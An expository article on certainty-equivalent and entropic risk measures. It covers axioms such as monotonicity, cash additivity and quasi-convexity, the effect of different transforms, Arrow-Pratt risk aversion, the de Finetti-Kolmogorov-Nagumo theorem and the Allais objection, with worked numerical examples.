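# Certainty-equivalent risk measures and the entropic risk measure

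## Risk measures on positions and on distributions

A risk measure assigns a single number to an uncertain profit, with a higher number meaning more risk. Banks, insurers and their regulators use these numbers to decide how much capital a firm must hold against losses, and economists use them to rank gambles. Certainty-equivalent risk measures are a family that comes from expected utility theory. They take the sure amount that a person would value the same as the gamble and change its sign. The risk is −f⁻¹(E[f(X)]), where X is the profit, E is the expectation (the probability-weighted average) and f is a continuous, strictly decreasing function. An exponential f gives the best-known member of the family, the entropic risk measure.

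The axiomatic study of risk measures began with *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which proposed four properties a measure ought to have and examined the methods exchanges and regulators were using. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) describes the result as a theory of capital requirements, in which the risk of a position is the amount of money somebody must add to make it acceptable to a supervisor.

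A position X assigns a profit to every state of the world, with gains positive and losses negative. A risk measure ρ must be monotone, meaning that if X pays at least as much as Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). Variance, the traditional risk measure in portfolio theory, is not monotone. A coin toss that pays 1 or 3 has variance 1 and a sure payment of 0 has variance 0, but a supervisor would not consider the toss riskier, because it pays more in every state. Hamel (2018) adds in *Monetary Measures of Risk* that variance weighs gains and losses symmetrically.

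Much of the literature uses the opposite sign convention. *Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications* (Centrone, Hitaj and colleagues, 2026) counts gains as positive, as this report does, and contrasts this with the "actuarial" convention, in which the input is a loss and the risk measure increases with it. A formula that uses the actuarial convention needs X replaced by −X before it can be compared with those below.

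### Utility and the certainty equivalent

A coin toss that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails has a mean of 50, but many people would swap it for much less than 50 in cash. To account for this, expected utility theory ranks gambles by E[u(X)] instead of E[X], where u is an increasing function called the utility function. If u(x) = √x, the expected utility of the toss is ½·10 + ½·0 = 5. A sure payment of 25 also has utility 5, so 25 is the certainty equivalent of the toss. The mean exceeds the certainty equivalent by 25, a gap that *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2015) calls the risk premium.

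The certainty equivalent falls short of the mean because the square root is concave: its graph bends downwards, so every tangent line lies on or above it. Write m for the mean of X and s for the slope of the tangent at m. Then u(x) ≤ u(m) + s(x − m) for every x. Taking expectations on both sides removes the last term, since X − m averages to zero, and leaves

E[u(X)] ≤ u(E[X]).

This is Jensen's inequality. The inequality is reversed for a convex function, whose graph bends upwards. A person with u(x) = x² would value the same toss at about 70.7, more than its mean. De Giorgi and Mahmoud recount that, within expected utility theory, a person prefers the mean of every gamble to the gamble itself exactly when u is concave.

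Changing the sign of the certainty equivalent gives a risk of −25 for the square-root investor, and a negative risk means the position is worth having.

### From positions to distributions

The calculation of the 25 used only the payoffs and their probabilities, so it made no difference whether heads or tails paid the money. A risk measure is law-invariant if, as here, positions with the same distribution have the same risk. Such a measure can be written either as a function ρ of the position X or as a function Φ of the distribution P of X, with ρ(X) = Φ(P). Decision theorists usually call P a lottery. Translating between the two forms requires a set of states rich enough to support every distribution and, when needed, an independent coin toss. The theory assumes this throughout.

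A distribution doesn't record which state each payoff occurs in, so the condition "pays at least as much in every state" can't be applied to distributions. First-order stochastic dominance replaces it. A lottery P dominates a lottery Q if, for every amount x, the probability of ending with x or less is no greater under P than under Q. Suppose two states are equally likely, and one position pays (0, −4) in states 1 and 2 while another pays (−5, −1). The first position pays less in state 2, but its distribution dominates. Swapping its payoffs gives (−4, 0), which has the same distribution and pays 1 more than (−5, −1) in both states. A law-invariant measure assigns (0, −4) and (−4, 0) the same risk, and a monotone measure assigns (−4, 0) no more risk than (−5, −1), so a measure with both properties assigns (0, −4) no more risk than (−5, −1). Föllmer and Weber generalize this argument by ordering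 the outcomes of both positions from worst to best, and show that a monotone, law-invariant measure always respects first-order dominance.

Many risk measures have one more property, cash additivity:

ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m for every sure amount m.

Under cash additivity, adding 10 in cash to a position lowers its risk by exactly 10. This property is also called "translation invariance" or "cash invariance". On distributions, it means that shifting every outcome of a lottery up by m lowers the lottery's risk by m. A supervisor can therefore read ρ(X) as an amount of money, because the position X + ρ(X) has risk zero. If positions with risk at most zero count as acceptable, then ρ(X) is the smallest amount of cash that makes X acceptable when added to it.

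Certainty equivalents do not automatically have this property. If 100 is added to the coin toss above, so that it pays 200 or 100, the square-root investor's certainty equivalent rises from 25 to about 145.7, and the risk falls by about 120.7 rather than 100.

El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, objected to the rule that adding m to a position lowers its risk by exactly m. They argued that when interest rates are uncertain, discounting future money to today's value carries its own risk. They proposed a weaker rule, under which adding m lowers the risk by at most m. Föllmer and Weber keep the strict rule by assuming that every position is already in discounted units, which is convenient but leaves the discounting risk outside the measure.

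### Averaging and mixing

A pair of risks can be combined in two natural ways. Averaging positions X and Y means holding a fraction λ of X and 1−λ of Y, with λ between 0 and 1, so the payoff in each state is λX + (1−λ)Y. Mixing their distributions P and Q means choosing one asset at random, independently of the payoffs, with probability λ for X and 1−λ for Y. The payoff then has distribution λP + (1−λ)Q.

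Let X pay (0, −4) and Y pay (−4, 0) in two equally likely states, and take λ = ½.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −4 |
| Y | −4 | 0 |
| Half of each | −2 | −2 |
| Coin shows heads: hold X | 0 | −4 |
| Coin shows tails: hold Y | −4 | 0 |

Holding half of each asset loses 2 for certain. Tossing a coin to choose between X and Y gives four equally likely cases, two of which lose 4. The holder then faces a 50:50 chance of 0 or −4, which is the same lottery as holding X or Y alone.

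The result of averaging depends on how the assets move together. If Y were a copy of X, half of each would again pay (0, −4). If the two were independent, half of each would pay 0, −2 or −4 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Mixing gives the same result in all these cases, because P and Q don't describe how the assets move together.

*Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes* (He, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers law-invariant preferences that satisfy a mild continuity condition. It shows that anyone who likes averaging pairs with the same distribution that move in opposite directions, as X and Y do here, must prefer the mean of any gamble to the gamble itself. The proof averages a gamble with a copy that moves in the opposite direction, then repeatedly does the same to the result. The mean stays the same while the range shrinks towards it. In the example above, one round is enough. Liking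 averages of pairs that rise and fall together does not imply this preference for the mean, and is compatible even with strict risk seeking.

Mixing also amounts to averaging and then adding noise with mean zero. In the example, the coin-toss holder ends up with −2 plus or minus 2, depending on the coin. Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, state that, in general, once the payoffs of X and Y are known but before the coin lands, the expected payoff of the mix equals the payoff of the average. They conclude that mixing adds a risk factor, whereas averaging diversifies.

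The average of two sure amounts, 0 and −4, is −2, which is also sure. Mixing them with equal probability instead gives a gamble with variance 4. Wang and Wu (2022), in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, cite variance as a case where the two operations have opposite effects, since averaging never raises it above the weighted average of the two variances and mixing never lowers it below that average.

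### Convex and quasi-convex

Both operations allow the same two questions about the risk of a combination. Is it at most the weighted average of the two risks? If so for every pair and every λ, the measure is convex. Is it at most the larger of the two risks? Then the measure is quasi-convex. On positions the conditions read

convex: ρ(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1−λ)ρ(Y)

quasi-convex: ρ(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≤ max{ρ(X), ρ(Y)}

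and on distributions

convex: Φ(λP + (1−λ)Q) ≤ λΦ(P) + (1−λ)Φ(Q)

quasi-convex: Φ(λP + (1−λ)Q) ≤ max{Φ(P), Φ(Q)}.

Convexity implies quasi-convexity, because a weighted average never exceeds the larger of its terms. The converse fails. If two risks are 0 and 4, an equal combination with risk 3 satisfies quasi-convexity but violates convexity. Wang and Wu point out that quasi-convexity depends only on how risks are ranked, so any increasing transformation of the scale preserves it, whereas convexity depends on the numerical values.

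Drapeau and Kupper (2012), in *Risk Preferences and their Robust Representation*, base their account of risk entirely on monotonicity and quasi-convexity. They stress that quasi-convexity means different things depending on what is being combined. For positions, it means that diversification should not increase risk, while for lotteries it concerns randomization. A measure may satisfy one version and violate the other.

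Value at Risk, the banking industry's standard measure, is quasi-convex on distributions but not on positions. At the 5 per cent level, it is the smallest amount of cash that, when added to a position, brings the probability of a loss down to 5 per cent or less. Suppose X and Y each lose 100 with probability 4 per cent and otherwise pay nothing, and the two losses never happen together. Each has a Value at Risk of 0. A position made up of half of each loses 50 with probability 8 per cent, so diversifying raises the Value at Risk to 50. If a coin toss instead decides whether to hold all of X or all of Y, the probability of losing 100 is still 4 per cent and the Value at Risk is still 0.

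Average Value at Risk, by contrast, is convex on positions but not on distributions. At the 50 per cent level, it is minus the average payoff over the worst half of the probability. A sure payoff of 0 and a lottery that pays −1 with probability ¼ and +1 with probability ¾ therefore both have risk 0. An equal mixture of the two distributions pays −1 with probability ⅛ and 0 with probability ½, so its worst half averages −¼ and its risk is ¼.

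Quasi-convexity on distributions is therefore a disputable requirement. Frittelli, Maggis and Peri (2013), in *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value at Risk with Probability/Loss Function*, defend it using compound lotteries. They argue that if P and Q are both acceptable at some level, a lottery that randomizes between them should also be acceptable at that level, because the holder ends up with one or the other. Acciaio and Svindland reply that the randomization is itself an extra risk and that the property is "not necessarily a natural" one. The defence seems reasonable as an argument for consistency before and after the lottery is resolved, but it does not support the idea that mixing reduces risk.

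Quasi-convexity on distributions implies quasi-convexity on positions if adding mean-zero noise to a position never lowers the measure. The mix is the average plus such noise, so the risk of the average is at most the risk of the mix. By quasi-convexity on distributions, the risk of the mix is at most the larger of the two original risks, so the same bound holds for the average. This argument does not apply to Value at Risk, because adding noise can lower it. In the example above, the noise of the coin toss cut it from 50 to 0.

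### Where cash additivity closes the gap

For a cash-additive measure on positions, quasi-convexity implies convexity. Suppose X has risk 1 and Y has risk 5. Removing 4 in cash from X raises its risk to 5, the same as Y's. A portfolio of half the reduced X and half Y then has risk at most 5 by quasi-convexity. This portfolio is half the original X and half Y, minus 2 in cash, so without the cash removal its risk is at most 3, the average of 1 and 5. *Intrinsic risk measures* (2016) gives this argument, shifting one position until the two risks are equal.

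Shifting both positions makes the general proof a line or two long. X + ρ(X) and Y + ρ(Y) each have risk 0, so by quasi-convexity their combination with weights λ and 1−λ has risk at most 0. That combination is λX + (1−λ)Y plus the sure amount λρ(X) + (1−λ)ρ(Y). Cash additivity takes the sure amount outside:

ρ(λX + (1−λ)Y) − [λρ(X) + (1−λ)ρ(Y)] ≤ 0,

which is convexity. Without cash additivity the argument has nothing to stand on. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, in *Risk Measures*, accordingly hold that once the axiom weakens, the diversification principle amounts to quasi-convexity and no more.

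On distributions the step fails even with cash additivity. If different amounts of cash are added to P and Q before the coin toss, the amount received depends on the toss, so the mix has not gained a sure amount. In the earlier example of a sure 0 and a sure −4, adding 4 to the losing lottery makes both a sure 0, so their mix is also a sure 0. Recovering the original mix would require withdrawing 4 on tails and nothing on heads, but cash additivity applies only to sure amounts.

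Frittelli and colleagues give the worst-case measure, the largest loss that can occur, as a counterexample. It is cash-additive, and it is quasi-convex on distributions because the worst outcome of a mix is the worse of the two worst outcomes. But it is not convex on distributions. A sure payoff of 0 has risk 0, and a sure payoff of −4 has risk 4. An equal mix of the two can still lose 4, so its risk is 4, while convexity would allow at most 2.

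## Building the measure: transform, average, invert

The worst-case measure depends only on the largest possible loss. Frittelli and colleagues also give a simple recipe for risk measures that depend on every outcome. It starts from a function f on the real line that is continuous, strictly decreasing and bounded from below, so that its values never drop under some fixed number. The risk of a lottery P is then

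Φ_f(P) = −f⁻¹(∫ f dP).

Because f is decreasing, it acts as a penalty that grows as the outcome falls. The integral ∫ f dP is the average penalty, weighted by the probabilities in P. Applying f⁻¹ to this average gives the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount with the same penalty. The minus sign turns this amount into a risk.

Take a lottery that wins or loses 1 with equal chance, and compare an exponential penalty with a logistic one.

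| | f(x) = exp(−x) | f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for winning 1 | 0.368 | 0.269 |
| Penalty for losing 1 | 2.718 | 0.731 |
| Average penalty | 1.543 | 0.5 |
| Sure amount with that penalty | −0.434 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.434 | 0 |

With the exponential, losing 1 instead of breaking even adds 1.718 to the penalty, while winning 1 subtracts only 0.632. The average penalty is (e + 1/e)/2 = cosh 1, so the risk is ln cosh 1 ≈ 0.434. The exponential gives the entropic risk measure with γ = 1. The logistic function satisfies f(x) + f(−x) = 1, so the penalties for winning and losing the same amount average to ½, which is f(0). Every lottery symmetric about zero therefore has risk 0 under the logistic.

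### What each assumption on f does

Continuity guarantees that some sure amount has a penalty equal to the average. Suppose instead that f is exp(−x) + 10 for losses and exp(−x) otherwise. A lottery that loses 1 or breaks even with equal chance then has an average penalty of about 6.86. No sure amount has that penalty, because f jumps from 11 down to 1 at zero.

Páles and Pasteczka (2024), in *Equality and Comparison of Generalized Quasiarithmetic Means*, fill such gaps by extending the inverse across the jump, which here sends 6.86 to 0. The lottery then has risk 0, the same as breaking even for certain, although half the time it loses 1. Replacing "break even" with "win 1" lowers the average penalty to 6.54, which still lies in the gap, so the risk stays at 0. Páles and Pasteczka prove that every transform with a jump gives some lottery with different outcomes its own best or worst outcome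 as certainty equivalent, and leaves the risk unchanged after some improvements.

Strict monotonicity guarantees that only one sure amount matches the average penalty. The function f(x) = max(−x, 0) is not strictly monotone, since it gives every gain the same penalty of zero. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) handles such flat stretches by defining the certainty equivalent as the least sure payoff that leaves the decision maker at least as satisfied as the original payoff does. Under that definition, a sure gain of 5 has a certainty equivalent of 0 for this f.

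The lower bound matters for lotteries with very large gains. With f(x) = −x, which has no lower bound, the risk is minus the mean. A lottery with an infinite mean would then have risk −∞, and if the gains and the losses both had infinite averages, the mean would not exist. If f has a lower bound, the average penalty always exists, though it may be infinite. Every penalty is strictly above the greatest lower bound of f, so the average is too. The certainty equivalent therefore can't be +∞, and the risk can't be −∞.

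However, the risk can be +∞. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads and loses 1 for every toss, for an average loss of 2. Under the exponential transform, a game of n tosses has penalty eⁿ and probability 1/2ⁿ, so it contributes (e/2)ⁿ to the average. These contributions grow without limit because e/2 is greater than 1, so the risk is +∞. Under the logistic transform, no penalty exceeds 1, the average penalty is about 0.828, and the risk is about 1.57. A transform bounded on both sides always gives a finite risk, because the average penalty falls strictly inside the range of f.

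The bounds on f that keep the measure finite also limit the attitudes to risk it can represent. A strictly decreasing convex function on the whole line must rise without limit as losses grow, so an f with an upper bound can't be convex everywhere. The matching utility function −f then can't be concave everywhere, and the measure assigns some gambles less risk than it assigns to receiving their means for certain. In the coin game, for example, the logistic risk of 1.57 is less than the average loss of 2. The lower bound rules out f(x) = −x and every other concave f, so the measure can't be risk-neutral or risk-seeking across the whole line.

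Restricting the positions is another way to avoid infinite values. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2017) and *Submodular Risk Measures* (Wang and Yu, 2026) allow only positions whose gains and losses stay within some limit. For such positions, a continuous, strictly decreasing f does not have to be bounded.

### Elementary properties

A sure amount c has risk −c. Its average penalty is simply f(c), and f⁻¹ returns c.

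If P first-order dominates Q, then P has lower risk. Pairing their outcomes from worst to best gives positions X and Y with X ≥ Y, and hence f(X) ≤ f(Y), in every state. P therefore has the lower average penalty and, since f⁻¹ is decreasing, the higher certainty equivalent and the lower risk. Together with the rule for sure amounts, this implies that a lottery's certainty equivalent lies between its worst and best outcomes.

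Replacing f by g = af + b, with a > 0, doesn't change the certainty equivalents. The average penalty becomes a∫ f dP + b, and g⁻¹ subtracts b and divides by a before applying f⁻¹. The level and the unit of the penalty are therefore arbitrary. Páles and Pasteczka also state the converse, that two continuous transforms give the same certainty equivalents only if they are related in this way. To establish this relation, it's enough that the two transforms give the same certainty equivalent for every 50:50 lottery between two amounts. Anyone who knew the risk of all these lotteries could in principle work out f, up to the choice of a and b, and hence the risk of every other lottery.

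The last property is continuity from above. If each lottery in a sequence P₁, P₂, … is dominated by the one before, and the sequence converges to P, then Φ_f(Pₙ) rises to Φ_f(P). Convergence here means that the probability of ending with x or less approaches its value under P at every x to which P gives zero probability. Frittelli and colleagues leave the proof to the reader. The average penalties rise and never exceed ∫ f dP, so we only need to show that their limit is not smaller than ∫ f dP. If we cap the penalty at a level K, the capped penalty is continuous and bounded, so its average under Pₙ converges to its average under P. The limit of the uncapped averages is therefore at least the capped average under P, for every K. As K grows, this capped average approaches ∫ f dP, so the uncapped averages converge to ∫ f dP. Since −f⁻¹ is continuous and increasing, applying it shows that Φ_f(Pₙ)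 rises to Φ_f(P).

The corresponding statement can fail for improving sequences. Let Pₙ be a lottery that yields the coin game above with probability 1/n and otherwise pays nothing. As n grows, the lotteries improve and converge to a sure 0, which has risk 0. But under the exponential transform every Pₙ has risk +∞, because 1/n times an infinite average is still infinite. With a transform bounded above and below, the risks do converge to 0.

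For monotone measures, Frittelli and colleagues show that continuity from above is equivalent to lower semicontinuity. Lower semicontinuity means that if a sequence of lotteries, each with risk at most k, converges to P in any manner, then P also has risk at most k. The limit can still be safer than the lotteries that approach it, as in the example.

### The same measure in terms of utility

Setting u = −f turns the penalty into an increasing utility function. Since u⁻¹(y) = f⁻¹(−y), the two minus signs cancel:

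Φ_f(P) = −u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), where X has distribution P.

The exponential penalty corresponds to u(x) = −exp(−x), and a lower bound on f is an upper bound on u. Wang and Yu instead work with the loss L = −X and the function ℓ(x) = −u(−x) = f(−x), so the risk is ℓ⁻¹(E[ℓ(L)]). This formula has no minus sign, and the risk is the sure loss that is exactly as bad as the uncertain one.

The usual test of whether u is concave compares certainty equivalents with means. Wang and Yu give a less familiar test, which rearranges two positions into two accounts so that in every state the first account receives the larger payoff and the second the smaller. They prove that ℓ is convex, or equivalently that u is concave, if and only if this rearrangement never raises the sum of the two risks, whatever the positions.

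Each state still contains the same two payoffs, so the sum of the two average penalties doesn't change. The rearrangement only moves the averages further apart. If f is convex, −f⁻¹ is increasing and concave, so moving its two arguments further apart while keeping their sum fixed can't raise the sum of its values.

The logistic measure fails this test because the logistic utility is concave for gains but convex for losses. Two positions that pay (0, −2) and (−2, 0) in two equally likely states each have a logistic risk of about 0.802, for a total of 1.604. The rearranged accounts pay a sure 0 and a sure −2, and their risks add up to 2.

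These figures also show that the logistic measure isn't cash-additive. The lottery between 1 and −1 has risk 0. Taking away 1 in cash turns it into the lottery between 0 and −2, which raises the risk by 0.802 instead of 1. Under the exponential transform, the risk rises by exactly 1, from 0.434 to 1.434.

### Comparing two transforms

Some transforms lead to more cautious measures than others, and the curvature of f determines which. The second derivative f″ alone can't serve as a yardstick. As Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, points out for utility functions, it changes when the function is rescaled. Doubling f doubles f″ but leaves the measure as it was. Dividing by the first derivative removes the problem, and gives the coefficient of absolute risk aversion:

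A(x) = −f″(x)/f′(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

Economists name it after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of a paper from 1964, relates this coefficient to the risk premium. For small risks, the relation follows from a Taylor expansion. Let X have mean m, variance s² and certainty equivalent c. Near m, the expected utility is about u(m) + ½u″(m)s², while the utility of the certainty equivalent is about u(m) + u′(m)(c − m). The two must be equal, so

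c ≈ m − ½A(m)s²,

which is the approximation that Bäuerle and Rieder use. For the exponential with γ = 1, A equals 1 everywhere. The approximate risk of winning or losing 1 is then 0.5, compared with the exact 0.434. If the stake is 0.1, the approximation gives 0.005 and the exact risk is 0.00499.

The coefficient also settles the comparison for large risks. Let u and v be two smooth utility functions with positive slopes, and let c_u and c_v be the certainty equivalents they assign to the same lottery. Since both functions are increasing, u can be written as r(v), where r is increasing. Differentiating twice and dividing gives

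−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ − v′ · r″(v)/r′(v).

So u has a coefficient at least as high as v at every x exactly when r″ is never positive, that is, when r is concave. By Jensen's inequality,

u(c_u) = E[r(v(X))] ≤ r(E[v(X)]) = r(v(c_v)) = u(c_v),

and therefore c_u ≤ c_v. The function with the higher coefficient gives a risk at least as high for every lottery. Conversely, if its coefficient were lower on some stretch of outcomes, r would be strictly convex there, and lotteries confined to that stretch would reverse the inequality.

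*On the Best Hardy Constant for Quasi-Arithmetic Means and Homogeneous Deviation Means* (Páles and Pasteczka, 2018) credits the comparison to Jan Mikusiński, who proved it in 1948 as a theorem about means. Páles and Pasteczka's 2024 paper also gives a version that needs no derivatives. In terms of penalties, Φ_f(P) ≥ Φ_g(P) for every lottery P exactly when f is a convex function of g, and again it is enough to check 50:50 lotteries.

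The coefficient also affects behaviour. By Crawford's theorem, if two risk-averse people divide the same wealth between a safe asset and a risky one with a higher mean return, the person with the higher coefficient never puts more into the risky asset. Bäuerle and Rieder study decisions about when to stop, such as when a house seller who receives offers one at a time and pays maintenance costs while waiting should accept one. They show that a more risk-averse decision maker never stops later than a less risk-averse one.

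Many pairs of transforms cannot be ranked because their coefficients cross. The logistic has A(x) = tanh(x/2), which is positive for gains, negative for losses and always between −1 and 1. The plain mean has a coefficient of zero, so the logistic measure is more cautious than the mean about gains and less cautious about losses. For a fair toss between 0 and 2, the logistic certainty equivalent is 0.802, below the mean of 1. For a fair toss between 0 and −2, it is −0.802, above the mean of −1.

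Exponential transforms can still provide bounds for a measure of this kind. *Lower Estimation of the Difference Among Quasi-Arithmetic Means* (Pasteczka, 2016) notes that if the coefficient stays between −K and K, the certainty equivalent lies between those of the exponential utilities with coefficients K and −K. For the toss between 0 and 2, K = 1 gives bounds of 0.566 and 1.434, and the logistic value of 0.802 falls between them.

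The ranking doesn't show how far apart two measures are. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Pasteczka calculates that the exponential means with parameters 15 and 20 can differ by up to 0.212. A lottery that pays 1 except for a chance of about one in 1.2 million of paying 0 comes close to this maximum. Its certainty equivalent is 0.91 with γ = 15 and 0.70 with γ = 20. Pasteczka also derives a general lower bound on the largest gap between two means from their coefficients, but for this pair the bound is only about 0.00000006, so it is of little use for judging how much the choice of transform matters in practice.

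### Power and logarithmic transforms

The square root, other power functions and the logarithm are common choices of utility, but they don't fit the recipe above because a square root or logarithm isn't real for negative numbers. These functions work only for positive outcomes, such as a person's total wealth. The square-root investor values the toss between 100 and 200 at about 145.7. For the same toss, logarithmic utility gives the geometric mean, about 141.4, and the penalty f(x) = 1/x gives the harmonic mean, about 133.3.

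All of these are power means, which come from the utility xᵖ for p > 0, ln x for p = 0 and −xᵖ for p < 0. Their coefficient is A(x) = (1 − p)/x, so a lower p means more caution, and when p is below 1, caution falls as wealth grows. Doubling every outcome doubles the certainty equivalent. Páles and Pasteczka use the quantity 1 − xA(x), which equals p for a power mean, to place other transforms on the same scale. If this quantity stays between q and p for some transform, that transform's certainty equivalent lies between the power means with exponents q and p.

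Under logarithmic utility, even an outcome of zero causes difficulty. A fair coin toss between 0 and 100 has an infinite average penalty and a certainty equivalent of 0, whereas square-root utility values it at 25. The usual way to allow for losses is to add the holder's initial wealth w and use f(x) = −ln(w + x). The risk then depends on w. An even chance of winning or losing 50 has a risk of about 13.4 for someone with 100 and about 1.25 for someone with 1,000. The measure still doesn't cover lotteries that could lose more than w, because the logarithm is undefined for negative numbers.

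## Axioms that lead to certainty equivalents and to the exponential

Choosing f first does not explain why anyone should measure risk this way. Andrei Kolmogorov, Mitio Nagumo and Bruno de Finetti instead started with properties that an average of uncertain amounts ought to have, and showed that every average with those properties comes from some f. Kolmogorov and Nagumo independently treated averages of finitely many numbers in 1930, and de Finetti extended the result to probability distributions in 1931. In *Utility and Means in the 1930s*, Muliere and Parmigiani (1993) argue that this work anticipated key ideas in today's normative theories of rational choice, and relate it to the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

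### The theorem of de Finetti, Kolmogorov and Nagumo

Consider all lotteries whose outcomes lie between a worst amount w and a best amount b. Let c assign a number to each of them, with these properties:

- Constancy: if P pays x for certain, then c(P) = x.
- Strict dominance: if P first-order dominates Q and the two lotteries differ, then c(P) > c(Q).
- Replacement: if c(P) = c(Q), then c(λP + (1−λ)R) = c(λQ + (1−λ)R) for every lottery R and every λ between 0 and 1.

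Then there is a continuous, strictly decreasing f with c(P) = f⁻¹(∫ f dP), so −c is a certainty-equivalent risk measure. Bäuerle and Rieder state the theorem for positions instead of lotteries, which makes law invariance an additional axiom. In *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) defend law invariance on the statistical grounds that observations of a random quantity can reveal its distribution, but nobody observes the abstract states of the world.

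The proof compares every outcome with a lottery Lₚ between the two extremes, which pays b with probability p and w otherwise. By strict dominance, c(Lₚ) increases with p, from w at p = 0 to b at p = 1. It is also continuous. If it jumped at some p above zero, mixing the lotteries with a further chance of w would create a jump at every smaller positive probability, but an increasing function can have only countably many jumps. The same argument with b in place of w rules out a jump at p = 0. So for every amount x from w to b, there is exactly one probability p(x) at which the lottery is worth x.

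Now take a lottery that pays x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ. Replacement lets us exchange x₁ for its equivalent gamble between b and w without changing the value of the whole, then do the same with x₂, and so on. In the end only b and w remain as outcomes, and the probability of b is q₁p(x₁) + … + qₙp(xₙ), which is E[p(X)]. The original lottery is therefore worth the same as the gamble that pays b with this probability:

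p(c(P)) = E[p(X)], so c(P) = p⁻¹(E[p(X)]).

This is a certainty equivalent with utility function p. The matching transform is f(x) = 1 − p(x), so the penalty for x is the probability of the worst outcome in the gamble that is exactly as good as x.

For the square-root investor, with w = 0 and b = 100, p(x) is √x/10. A sure 25 is worth a 50 per cent chance of 100, and a sure 64 is worth an 80 per cent chance. A fair toss between 25 and 64 is then worth a 65 per cent chance of 100, which is worth a sure 42.25.

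To extend the result to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, we round all outcomes down to a grid, and then up. This gives two finite lotteries whose values bound that of the original and approach each other as the grid becomes finer. To cover the whole line, we can widen the interval [w, b] step by step. Each new transform agrees with the previous one on the old interval, up to an additive constant and a scale factor, so a single f works everywhere.

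The dominance axiom has to be strict. The worst-case measure satisfies constancy, replacement and weak dominance, which requires only that an improvement never lower the value. But it doesn't come from any f, because it ignores improvements to every outcome except the worst.

The theorem also assumes that every lottery has a certainty equivalent. *On the Existence of Certainty Equivalents of Various Relevant Types* (Alcantud and Bosi, 2003) gives a preference for which this fails. In its example, λ units of a risky asset plus a sure amount μ have the value λ + 1 − exp(−μ). A sure amount alone always has a value below 1, so two units of the asset are better than any sure amount.

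### Replacement and independence

Modern accounts of expected utility start from the independence axiom. Under this axiom, a person prefers P to Q exactly when they prefer λP + (1−λ)R to λQ + (1−λ)R, for every R and every λ strictly between 0 and 1. Given constancy and strict dominance, independence is equivalent to replacement, even though replacement covers only lotteries that are equally good.

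Suppose P is better than Q. Replacement lets us exchange each for its certainty equivalent inside the mixture. The two mixtures then differ only where one pays c(P) and the other pays the smaller amount c(Q), so strict dominance ranks them in the same order as P and Q. If P and Q are equally good, independence implies that neither mixture is better than the other.

*Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) also notes that the two conditions are equivalent when every option has a certainty equivalent. It then examines a weaker axiom for options whose payoffs depend on uncertain events. This axiom allows the exchange only when the options in the mixture move in opposite directions, but it still leads to expected utility and so admits no new preferences.

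The axiom has a counterpart for positions. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) report in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues obtained certainty equivalents from a condition on pairs of positions that pay the same outside some event. The ranking of such a pair must not depend on the common payoff. Kupper and Schachermayer derive the same formula from time consistency, a condition on how risk assessments at different dates fit together.

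### The Allais objection

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate this condition. Somebody draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the lotteries pay the following prizes, in millions:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. Many of the same people prefer D to C, because a 10 per cent chance feels much like an 11 per cent chance and 5 million is far more than 1 million. Yet on tickets 1 to 11, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. Only the common prize on the other 89 tickets differs. In terms of utility, preferring A to B means

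0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0),

and preferring D to C means the reverse inequality. No utility function satisfies both, so no certainty-equivalent measure ranks the four lotteries as these people do.

One reply is that independence describes how people should choose, even if they choose otherwise. Leonard Savage, who developed an axiomatic theory of expected utility with subjective probabilities, at first preferred A to B and D to C in a version of the example. After arranging the prizes in a table like the one above, he switched from D to C and concluded that choosing D had been an error.

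The normative case for independence also rests on consistency when information arrives in stages. Kupper and Schachermayer cite work by Mark Machina and others showing that preferences that violate independence lead to inconsistent plans, at least if people don't update those preferences suitably. Suppose people learn whether the ticket is one of the first 11 before they choose. If it is, both versions of the game offer the same choice between a sure 1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million. Someone who planned to take A in one version and D in the other must then break one of the plans.

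One can avoid the inconsistency by letting the choice depend on what tickets 12 to 100 would have paid. Some people may find this reasonable, since ending up with nothing is more painful after turning down a certain fortune. The consistency argument therefore doesn't show that Allais's subjects were irrational. It is stronger for capital requirements, because the same approach would make a bank's required capital depend on losses it can no longer suffer.

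Peter Fishburn weakened the axiom instead. In *Implicit Mean Value and Certainty Equivalence* (1986), the value of a lottery P is the unique y that solves

∫ φ(x, y) dP(x) = 0.

The function φ compares an outcome x with the candidate value y. It is strictly increasing in x, and swapping its arguments changes only its sign. With φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the solution is the ordinary certainty equivalent. Another choice is φ(x, y) = v(x)v(y)(u(x) − u(y)), where v is a positive weight. The value y then satisfies

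u(y) = E[v(X)u(X)] / E[v(X)].

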